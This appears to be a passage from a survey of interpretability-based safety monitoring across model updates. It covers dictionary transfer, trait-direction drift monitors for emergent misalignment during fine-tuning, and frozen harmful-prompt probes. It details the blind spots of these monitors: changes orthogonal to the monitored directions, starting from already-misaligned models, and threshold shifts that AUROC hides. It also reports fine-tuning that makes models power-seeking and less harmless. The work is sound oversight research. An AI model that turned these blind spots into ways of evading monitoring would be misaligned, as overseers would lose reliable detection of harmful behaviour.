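A chat model starts from the weights of its base model, so the old dictionary is much more likely to work on it without rotation. Kissane and colleagues tested this in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (2024). They measured the loss recovered, which is the share of the increase in loss from deleting a layer's activations that the reconstruction avoids. On Mistral-7B, the score was 98.85%, against a reference figure of 99.01%. McCann suggests that fine-tuning rotates the residual stream only slightly, which would fit this result.

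The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, so common ancestry doesn't guarantee that an old dictionary will work. When a transfer fails, the auditor should check the average and scale of the activations before concluding that the features changed, since a shift in either can break a dictionary.

A high score for the old dictionary also has to be interpreted carefully. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B contained at most a few hundred chat-specific latents, and an old dictionary that lacks so few directions can still recover nearly all the loss on ordinary text. The score shows that most of the old description still applies, but the missing directions could be the ones that matter for a safety audit. It is therefore worth examining the tokens that the old dictionary reconstructs worst, instead of relying on the average.

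### Comparing neurons directly

Much of this trouble would disappear if auditors could compare neurons. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't vary with the random seed used to train a dictionary, and no sparse recoding can split or merge them. The usual objection is that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things, which is why researchers train dictionaries.

Two publications challenge this objection. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one treats their positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

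If this holds widely, a comparison mainly has to account for permutation of the neurons. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's neuron order, so its neurons don't need to be matched. Soft matching can pair neurons across separately trained models, but a neuron in one model may not have a counterpart in the other.

ReLU and Llama-style blocks also allow a neuron to be rescaled, and in Llama-style blocks the factor can be negative. A negative factor swaps the neuron's positive and negative activations without changing the model's output. An auditor who treats the two signs as separate features therefore has to account for the swap, or an unchanged neuron will seem to have switched its two features.

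Neurons also cover only part of the model. The residual stream has none, and harmful behaviour that depends on attention heads or on small changes across thousands of neurons could be hard to recognise in a neuron-by-neuron comparison. This comparison is still an attractive first check for fine-tunes because it needs no dictionary and no alignment.

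## Following a model through its training checkpoints

A developer who saves checkpoints during training can compare dozens of versions instead of two, and may be able to stop a run that starts to go wrong. The comparison requires a reference frame, which is the set of directions or features used to measure every checkpoint. A fixed frame comes from the first checkpoint and stays the same, while a refitted frame changes with each checkpoint. The developer also has to choose how to measure drift, meaning how the activations on the same inputs have moved since the first checkpoint.

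| Choice | What the monitor then ignores | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed frame | changes outside the chosen directions | false alarms if the coordinates turn |
| Refitted frame | rotations of the coordinates | missing a concept that turns while later layers stay put |
| Drift divided by the starting activation's length | the scale of each model's activations | little within one run, where the divisor is constant |
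| Direction of drift only | how far the model has moved | missing a harmful run that points the same way as a harmless one |
| Magnitude of drift only | which way the model has moved | false alarms on long harmless runs |
| Separate dictionary for each checkpoint | depends on how one matches latents | counting dictionary noise as change |
| One dictionary for all checkpoints | rotations of each checkpoint | results that depend on which checkpoints it includes |

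### Seven directions from the starting model

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitor for it using a fixed set of seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence.

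They take all seven from the model before fine-tuning. For each trait, they run 30 questions under five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and subtract the second group's average activation from the first's. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction d. At each checkpoint k, they average one layer's activations over 115 neutral prompts to get h̄ₖ, and compute

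drift along d = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d / ‖h̄₀‖

The starting length ‖h̄₀‖ differs about 80-fold between the tested models, so raw drifts can't be compared across models. Dividing drift by this length doesn't change its direction or the order of the checkpoints within one model.

The formula implies that the monitor misses any change that averages out over the prompts or is perpendicular to all seven directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the perpendicular changes span at least 4,089 of the 4,096 dimensions. However, the monitor is not invariant to rescaling. If training lengthened every activation by 10%, RMSNorm could cancel the change before the next layer, but the monitor would still register a drift of 0.1 times the cosine between d and h̄₀ along each direction d.

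The team fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the model's answers to 72 open-ended questions, and the team counted the checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the scorable answers were misaligned. For each model, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven drifts on four calibration datasets.

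On 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC, the chance that a random dangerous checkpoint scores above a random safe one, was 0.989. The checkpoints come from only 36 runs, so the 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.4% to 3.6%. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous.

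The choice of directions mattered. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for style, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%. The length of the whole drift vector missed 24.0%, and the training loss missed 47.0%.

The monitor gives little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Stopping at that point may still sacrifice little task performance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested model behaviour at checkpoints every five steps and found that, on average, 93% of task learning came before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven misaligned runs, an earlier checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Behavioural tests like these are unaffected by function-preserving changes, but they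 take longer to run and can miss behaviour that the questions don't trigger.

### The same direction with different outcomes

Across the calibration runs, one axis of the seven-dimensional space explained 78.6% of the variance in drift. A model that moves along it mainly becomes less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. On Llama and Gemma, training on harmless maths problems and training on harmful medical advice both moved the model along this axis, with a cosine of about 0.98, so the two drifts had a cosine of at least roughly 0.92 with each other. Only the magnitude of the drift distinguished the two runs, so a monitor that used only cosines would give nearly the same reading for both and miss the danger. On Mistral and Qwen, the harmless runs also pointed further away from the axis, so direction was of some use in telling the runs apart.

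The distance a model moves along the axis isn't enough to predict its misalignment rate either. Nghiem and colleagues describe two Llama runs that both moved about 0.49 along it. The run trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, while the run trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%. Their seven separate drifts differed. Even a drift with a cosine of 0.98 to the axis has about a fifth of its length off the axis (√(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.20), and the full set of coordinates retains that part.

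For a more careful test, the team fine-tuned each model on the same questions about extreme sports, with either reckless or safety-conscious answers. On Llama, the safe version drifted 72% as much as the reckless one, but its misalignment rate was 0%, while the reckless version's was 22.2%. The monitor's predicted rates were 3.4% and 16.3%, respectively. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, though on Qwen it missed four of the eight dangerous ones.

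The size of a model's drift means something different under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. With LoRA, drift along the main axis grew over roughly 60 steps. When the team updated all the weights, it levelled off by step 10 and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. The seven-direction monitor, calibrated on LoRA runs, missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, although its AUROC was still 0.931. Lowering the alarm threshold from a predicted rate of 6% to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but the team found the lower threshold using the test labels.

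AUROC remained high because it depends only on the order of the scores, which an increasing rescaling preserves. But such a rescaling can change which scores cross an alarm's fixed threshold. Even paraphrasing the prompts that define the traits raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.989 to 0.984. A developer who changes the frame or the training method should therefore recalibrate the alarm, and AUROC won't show whether this is necessary.

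### Drift depends on where the run started

Because the monitor subtracts the starting activation, it can't detect any offset that the starting model and the checkpoint share. When Nghiem and colleagues started from models that were already misaligned, the alarm never fired at any threshold they tried. After recalibration, with the threshold for both danger and alarm at 22%, the monitor still missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. With the threshold at 15% or lower, it flagged every safe checkpoint. A developer who fine-tunes in several stages should therefore keep measuring drift from a version whose behaviour they have checked, instead of resetting it to zero at each stage.

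Long runs cause the opposite problem, because harmless drift accumulates. In harmless runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. A revised alarm also used the step number and the average drift per step, and was calibrated on another long harmless run. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in the long harmful runs, with no false alarms on three models and a false-alarm rate of 2.8% on Gemma.

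The margin was narrow, however. The alarm fired at a predicted probability of 0.5. At 0.6 it would have missed 26.4% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and at 0.4 it would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

### Following features through pretraining

A fixed frame is much harder to justify during pretraining. The first checkpoint has random weights, and McCann's comparison of an early and a final Pythia checkpoint suggests that a typical axis turned by about 44 degrees. Researchers therefore try to follow individual features while allowing their directions to change.

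Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate sparse dictionary for each of seven checkpoints at four layers in each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They paired latents from consecutive checkpoints by the correlation of their activations on 20,000 tokens and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched latent as a birth if it was in the later dictionary and as a death if it was in the earlier one.

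For the features that persisted longest, firing patterns at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with the final ones, but decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final directions. Matching by decoder cosine would have recorded most of these features as dying and being replaced. The paper concludes that a feature's function stabilizes before its direction does. But a rotation of the whole residual stream would produce the same result, because it would change the decoder directions without changing the firing patterns. Fitting one shared rotation between the checkpoints before computing the cosines would help distinguish the two explanations.

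The direction matters to the finished model. Replacing the persistent features' final decoder directions with those from step 1,000 raised Pythia-160M's prediction loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than the 0.90 from removing the features. But an old direction would fail in rotated coordinates even if the feature's role had stayed the same, so this result also leaves open whether the roles changed.

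Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoid matching by training one crosscoder on two or three checkpoints. They choose checkpoints where accuracy on subject–verb agreement jumps or the activations change sharply. They then measure each latent's indirect effect (IE), which is how much setting the latent to zero weakens the model's preference for the correct verb. To save computation, they approximate it from gradients. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

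|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A value of 0 means that the latent matters only at the first checkpoint, 1 means that it matters only at the second, and 0.5 means that it matters equally at both. The table shows this measure for the toy model, using the refusal score instead of the verb preference. At the first checkpoint, the harmfulness latent adds 3 to the refusal score. The relative norm is the second decoder's length divided by the sum of both decoders' lengths.

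| Change to the toy model | Firing correlation | Decoder cosine | Relative norm | Relative indirect effect | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness shrunk tenfold, weights unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | complies |
| Harmfulness shrunk tenfold, weights compensate | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | refuses |
| Harmfulness reversed, weights unchanged | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | complies |
| All activations rotated by 30 degrees, weights compensate | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | refuses |

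The relative indirect effect distinguishes the two cases of shrinking because it includes the later weights. It does not detect the reversal, where the latent's effect changes from +3 to −3, because the formula discards the sign. An auditor can detect the reversal by also reporting the signed effects.

Bayazit and colleagues checked the measure by removing the top ten latents for each task one at a time. For one agreement task and one pair of early Pythia-1B checkpoints, the measure's rank correlation with the ratio of the resulting effects was 0.934, compared with 0.316 for the relative norm. This was the largest gap; the two were much closer in most other comparisons, and the relative norm did slightly better in a few. The test also favours the indirect effect, which estimates nearly the same quantity that the test measures and was used to select the latents.

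The crosscoder can still give misleading results because its L1 penalty can split a shared concept into two exclusive latents, each of which would have an effect at only one checkpoint. It also reconstructs late checkpoints less accurately. In one crosscoder for three Pythia checkpoints, replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at the earliest checkpoint and 0.54 at the latest. A feature that seems to vanish late in training may therefore just be missing from the reconstruction.

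### When is a feature born?

Counts of births and deaths depend on the definition of a feature that persists. Stecher and colleagues call a feature in Pythia-160M persistent if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation. Stricter definitions seem to strengthen their claim that these features form early:

| Checkpoints required | Persistent features | Present by step 1,000 |
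|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 51 | 73% |
| 5 of 6 | 43 | 86% |
| 6 of 6 | 37 | 100% |

But the percentages correspond to the same 37 features in every row. Step 1,000 is the first of the six checkpoints, so a feature that appears in all six is present by then. The stricter definitions remove only features that arrived later.

The results also depend on the minimum firing rate, since the study counts a latent as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of tokens. Over a third of the persistent features present by step 1,000 were already weakly active in the random starting model, so their birth partly reflects crossing that threshold. A feature for a rare harmful behaviour could appear and disappear without ever counting as alive.

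The matching rule can also hide changes. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares dictionaries by the absolute value of the decoder cosine, with a threshold of 0.7. This rule suits comparisons between dictionaries for one model, but across checkpoints it would count a reversed harmfulness direction as a perfect match. The paper's stricter count also requires the encoders to agree on the pairing, which would increase the number of apparent feature births and deaths.

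Dictionary noise would produce apparent births and deaths of features even in an unchanged model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across random seeds with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. If each latent in an unchanged model independently had a 64% chance of being found again at the next checkpoint, only 0.64⁵, or about 11%, would seem to survive the five transitions from step 1,000 to the end.

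Real latents differ in how reproducible they are, so more would survive than this, and the survivors would be those that dictionaries recover most reliably. This could partly explain why, in Pythia-160M, 43% of the features with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. Broad firing may help a feature persist in the model, but it may also make the feature easier for each new dictionary to find. Stecher and colleagues report that the number of persistent features varied by at most 12% across seeds, but this doesn't show that the same features recurred.

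Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability generally falls with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, so an auditor who measures this noise by retraining dictionaries on one checkpoint has to do so for each layer. If retraining takes too much compute, *Neighbor Crowding* offers a partial substitute, which used six statistics from a single dictionary to predict which features would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869.

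If many features die suddenly, the dictionary may also have stopped working. In layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of live features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling. The activations had become longer on average, but their largest coordinates had shrunk about sevenfold and their variance was concentrated in far fewer directions. By the end of training, replacing this layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction hurt the model's performance more than replacing them with their average. The auditor should therefore check reconstruction quality at each checkpoint before interpreting feature deaths.

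### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fits one dictionary to 32 checkpoints to avoid matching across a whole training run. It fits the dictionary to the readout instead of to activations. The readout is the final matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. Each token has one row in this matrix, so rows correspond across checkpoints, and the method needs no text.

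As in a crosscoder, all checkpoints share one code for each token, and each feature has its own decoder vector at every checkpoint. A feature is active for a token when its value in the code times the length of its decoder vector exceeds a learned threshold. A feature can therefore appear or fade while keeping its place in the dictionary.

The method centres and rescales each checkpoint first, so it does not detect changes in the readout's average row or overall scale. To classify features as early-decaying, persistent or late-emerging, it also divides each feature's decoder lengths by their maximum. This removes differences in size between features, so a tiny feature and a dominant one can have the same profile.

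The choice of checkpoints still affects the result. In the Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features counted as early-decaying, but leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%. The timing of the main change was much more robust, falling between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training) in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries.

The readout also matters when dating a capability, because a monitor that relies on the model's answers can date it too late. By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's last activations could almost perfectly identify whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance.

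### Choosing a frame when the coordinates may turn

The toy model shows how refitting can hide a dangerous change. The difference between the harmful and harmless requests gives the direction (0, 1). If an update reverses the harmfulness coordinate, refitting gives (0, −1), and the gap between the requests along it is still 1. The refitted monitor therefore shows no change, although the refusal score has fallen from 5 to −1. A monitor with a fixed direction detects the reversal, because its gap changes from 1 to −1. But if an update rotates all activations by 90 degrees and the next weights compensate, the fixed monitor's gap falls to 0 and it raises a false alarm, while the refitted monitor correctly shows no change.

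Refitting hides the change being studied whenever the risk comes from how a direction relates to something that did not rotate with it, such as the next layer's weights. Rotation can matter a lot. In an experiment by He and colleagues, applying Pythia-1B's final readout to activations from step 1,000 raised accuracy on verb agreement from 0.800 to 0.925. Rotating the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible then reduced accuracy to 0.566.

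If the two readouts had differed only by a rotation, the fit would have recovered the old readout and its accuracy of 0.800. Instead, the fit matched the vocabulary as a whole but apparently disturbed the few directions that agreement depends on. In a related test with the dictionary's reconstruction of the readout, removing eight features reduced accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487. A safety-relevant distinction could depend on equally few directions.

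A fixed coordinate frame from a trusted starting model is the better default for a short fine-tune, because the coordinates have little time to rotate. The monitor should record both the size of the drift and all its coordinates.

For a long run, the developer can fit one rotation per layer on ordinary text and apply it to the fixed directions. The text should exclude the safety prompts, so that a change specific to harmful requests can't influence the fit. The developer should fit the rotation on far more tokens than there are coordinates and check it on held-out text. Where activations on ordinary text hardly vary, noise can determine the rotation, so it is safer to keep it close to the identity there.

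The developer also needs to compare each checkpoint with the trusted start, not only with its predecessor. If a direction turns 1.5 degrees the same way at each of 60 checkpoints, the cosine similarity between consecutive directions is 0.9997, but the final direction is perpendicular to the first. When there is a change in the fixed frame but not in the rotated frame, the developer can add the rotated harmfulness direction to the checkpoint's activations and test whether it still makes the model refuse.

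## Reusing a safety probe on an updated model

Developers also rely on fixed directions once a model is in use. A safety probe is a small, usually linear classifier that uses a model's activations to flag harmful requests or other risks. Training one requires labelled prompts, so a developer who updates the model would like to keep the old probe. Reusing it unchanged means assuming that the successor still uses the old coordinates, as with the trait directions used to monitor a training run. Because the probe's score is compared with a fixed threshold, the developer must also assume that the activations keep their scale and offset.

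For an activation vector x, the score is

s(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is an offset. The probe flags every prompt that scores at least T. Most developers first standardise each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation on the old model. This leaves the formula the same, because w and b can absorb both steps. Freezing the probe means keeping w, b, T and those means and standard deviations.

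AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't register every change that matters at a fixed threshold.

| Change to the successor's activations | New score | AUROC | False-positive rate at T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by t | s(x) + w · t | same | changes, unless t is perpendicular to w |
| Isotropic scaling by c | c(w · x) + b | same | changes, unless T = b |
| Rotation or per-coordinate scaling by a matrix M | (Mᵀw) · x + b | can change | can change |
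| Any change perpendicular to w | s(x) | same | same |
| Translation of the harmful prompts only | s(x) + w · t for those prompts | changes, unless t is perpendicular to w | same |

In the toy model, a probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 gives the harmless question a score of 0 and the harmful request a score of 1. If an update rotates all activations by 30 degrees and the next weights compensate, the scores become 0.50 and 1.37. The harmful request still scores higher, but a threshold of 0.4 now flags both. After a 90-degree rotation, the two scores are equal, as they were for the fixed training monitor.

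### One AUROC, many error rates

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. The table shows how five updates affect this probe.

| Update | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 0.92 | 15% | 83% |
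| All scores fall by 1.3 | 0.92 | 0.01% | 5% |
| All scores grow by a factor of 1.3 | 0.92 | 3.7% | 58% |
| Harmful prompts turn 35 degrees away from w | 0.88 | 1% | 25% |

If both classes' scores rise by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless average, so the probe flags the 15% of the harmless bell curve that lies above that point. An equal drop makes the probe miss nearly all harmful inputs. Neither shift changes AUROC. In the last row, the gap between the classes shrinks from 2 to 2 × cos 35° = 1.64, which lowers AUROC but leaves the false-positive rate unchanged. The developer therefore has to check AUROC as well as the false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use.

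### How often fine-tuning damages the ranking

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and tested them on quantised and fine-tuned copies of the models. There were 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and random seed, and all had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a probe as stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70.

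| Update | Cells | Median AUROC change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a 4-bit model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is too large to be noise, but the cells are far from independent. They come from only 21 updated models, and six of those are the LoRA models repeated with the adapter merged. None of the five quantisation methods rotates the residual stream, as QuaRot and SpinQuant do. A frozen probe would fail on a copy made with either of those, unless the developer applied the same rotation to w.

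The task mattered as much as the update. Based on Duan's totals, at least 82% of the fine-tuned cells for personal data had a large drop, compared with at most 12% for requests that a model should refuse. This may be partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to rewrite text containing personal data.

The models had mostly kept the information the probes needed. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC.

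### Why a large rotation can cost so little

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it to two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful ones that use the same words.

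Tsatsos defines the safety direction as the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones. This direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Yet the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Part of the explanation is that a frozen probe can keep most of the separation between the two classes after a 35-degree turn. It keeps a share cos θ, or 82%, if the classes form equal round clouds and the turn is the only problem. The successors also separated the classes better than their base models did, which offset some of the loss. Probes trained on the successors beat the base models' AUROC by 0.003 to 0.052. The frozen probes scored below these new probes in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

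The table applies the cos θ rule to the distilled models, starting from the AUROC of each successor's own probe. The raw angles come from cosines computed without standardising the coordinates.

| Base model | Angle, standardised | Angle, raw | AUROC on base model | AUROC predicted on successor | AUROC measured on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 35° | 29° | 0.878 | 0.83 | 0.875 |
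| Llama 3.1 8B | 35° | 24° | 0.908 | 0.89 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31° | 24° | 0.899 | 0.89 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 31° | 13° | 0.931 | 0.93 | 0.942 |

The frozen probes did better than expected from the angle in all four families, probably because much of the change in the safety direction was orthogonal to the probe's weight vector w. Suppose the safety direction changes from (0, 1) to (0.58, 1). This is a turn of 30 degrees, but a probe with w = (0, 1) still measures a gap of 1 between the classes. A rigid rotation by the same angle would have reduced the gap to 0.87.

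Many directions have no effect on the probe. Training with the usual penalty on large weights makes the probe's weight vector w a weighted sum of differences between the representations of training prompts, so w has no component along any direction in which those representations don't vary. XSTest has 450 prompts, so w lies within at most 449 of the 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions, and a turn into the others doesn't reduce the probe's performance. The evidence that this happened is indirect and comes from four model families. In the chat models, the frozen probes kept sometimes more and sometimes less of their performance than the angle predicts.

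Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation turned most of them by amounts similar to the safety direction. A 35-degree turn in the safety direction is therefore not, by itself, evidence that distillation damaged the model's safety.

### The angle is itself a choice

The raw angles in the table are smaller because a few coordinates with very large values dominate the calculation. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 11 degrees apart, but dividing the first coordinate by 10 makes them perpendicular. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 (51 to 8 degrees) depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave much steadier values. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosine by at most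 0.013 at the chosen layers.

Using too few prompts can also make an unchanged direction appear to have turned. If one estimates the same direction twice, from two separate samples of n prompts in d dimensions, the expected cosine between the estimates is about κ/(κ + 4), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ is the distance between the class averages, in units of the noise in one coordinate. With 512 prompts, 4,096 dimensions and ρ = 10, the cosine is 0.76, which matches a simulation in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) and corresponds to an apparent turn of 41 degrees. Tsatsos avoided most of this noise by running the same prompts through both models, and a noise correction changed the cosines by at most 0.03.

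In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also compared whole activations prompt by prompt. The distilled models' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of their base models. For checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning, the similarity stayed at 0.9998 or higher, and the frozen probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. These checkpoints' activations had barely changed, so the results can't show whether probes still work after reinforcement learning that changes a model more.

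A probe can also transfer well because it detects alarming words, which are the same for both models. On XSTest the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, but on OR-Bench the margin was as small as 0.03. The probes' ranking of prompts carried over to the distilled models, but their false-positive rate rose. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones.

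### When only the threshold fails

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and tested the frozen probes after each of 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates with two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

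In ten of these, the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The largest rise was in Mistral 7B, from 1.01% on the base model to 15.12% on the chat model. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria. The table shows six of the comparisons. Its ratios are averages over many random choices of calibration prompts, so Mistral's ratio is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.

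| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tune | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last post-training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
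| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row is close to the worked example with a shift of 1.3. The last row is the more dangerous failure, because the probe now misses nearly two thirds of harmful prompts and raises so few false alarms that users are unlikely to complain. CKA would not have revealed the problem in the Llama update either, since its lowest value at any layer was 0.993 even though the false-positive rate tripled.

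A shift and a stretch in the scores explain most of these changes. Shire and Kim rescaled the old model's scores on harmless inputs to match the new model's mean and standard deviation. This predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 test cases, while matching only the mean did so in 73%.

The shift can be almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, w, and still do damage. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on safety data, which moved the average harmless activation by 51 standard deviations at about 88 degrees to w. The component along w was therefore 51 × 0.041, or about 2.1 standard deviations. The same amount of training on general instructions moved the average by 29 standard deviations with a cosine of −0.001, so the component along w was close to zero. Each figure comes from a single training run. Safety training plausibly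 moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, though the experiment doesn't prove this.

The verdict also depends on how strict the threshold is. At a target of 5% false positives, the rate at least doubled in five comparisons instead of ten. In the worked example, a threshold set for 5% would flag 37% of harmless prompts after the shift. This is a larger absolute rise than at the 1% threshold, but the rate increases about sevenfold instead of fifteenfold. Looser thresholds will therefore look safer under a rule based on ratios, even when they cause more false alarms.

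Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat raised or lowered the probe's false-positive rate, depending on which tokens' activations it used. When Shire and Kim averaged activations over the user's message, the update multiplied the rate by 2.25. When they used the last token of the formatted prompt, the rate fell to 0.495 times its old value. They also reselected the layer and regularisation for the last-token version, so the choice of token may not be the only cause of the difference.

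### Why the AUROC results differ

Duan's large drops are consistent with the other two studies, which tested more favourable cases. Duan used six fixed layers, while both of those studies chose layers where the probe worked well. In Shire and Kim's experiments, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers, and by 0.157 with weaker regularisation. Duan also used only the activation at the last token, whereas they averaged over several tokens. Duan's probes held up best on the task most similar to Tsatsos's, which also used XSTest.

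Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests and found that ordinary probes on XSTest lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs had a median loss of about 0.9 points, and they say that none of their records separates the effects of model, data, task and amount of training. A developer can't safely infer from any of these studies that a particular probe's ranking of inputs will hold after an update.

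Duan's results for quantisation are also limited to ranking. The paper reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but the threshold is chosen to give that rate, so the measure doesn't show how the old threshold would perform. It also depends on just one or two harmless test prompts, since each task has at most about 150. How far quantisation shifts the false-positive rate of a frozen threshold is still an open question.

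### What each repair makes the probe ignore

Resetting the threshold is the simplest repair. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the successor and chooses a new T that flags 1% of them. A shift or stretch that preserves the order of the scores then no longer affects the false-positive rate. In Shire and Kim's nine comparisons, mostly between base and chat models, this brought the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average. A new threshold can't repair the ranking of the prompts, however, and on Mistral 7B the reset probe flagged 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* makes the same distinction with constructed scores, where a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift but less than half of that lost to a weaker signal.

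The accuracy of the new threshold depends on how many prompts are used to set it and what kind they are. Setting it at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 harmless prompts targets a 1% false-positive rate, and the true rate varies with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) resets a frozen probe's threshold with only 100 harmless prompts and a 5% target, for which the standard deviation is about 2 points. The prompts should also resemble those the probe will be used on. In Tsatsos's experiments, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, even though the model was the same.

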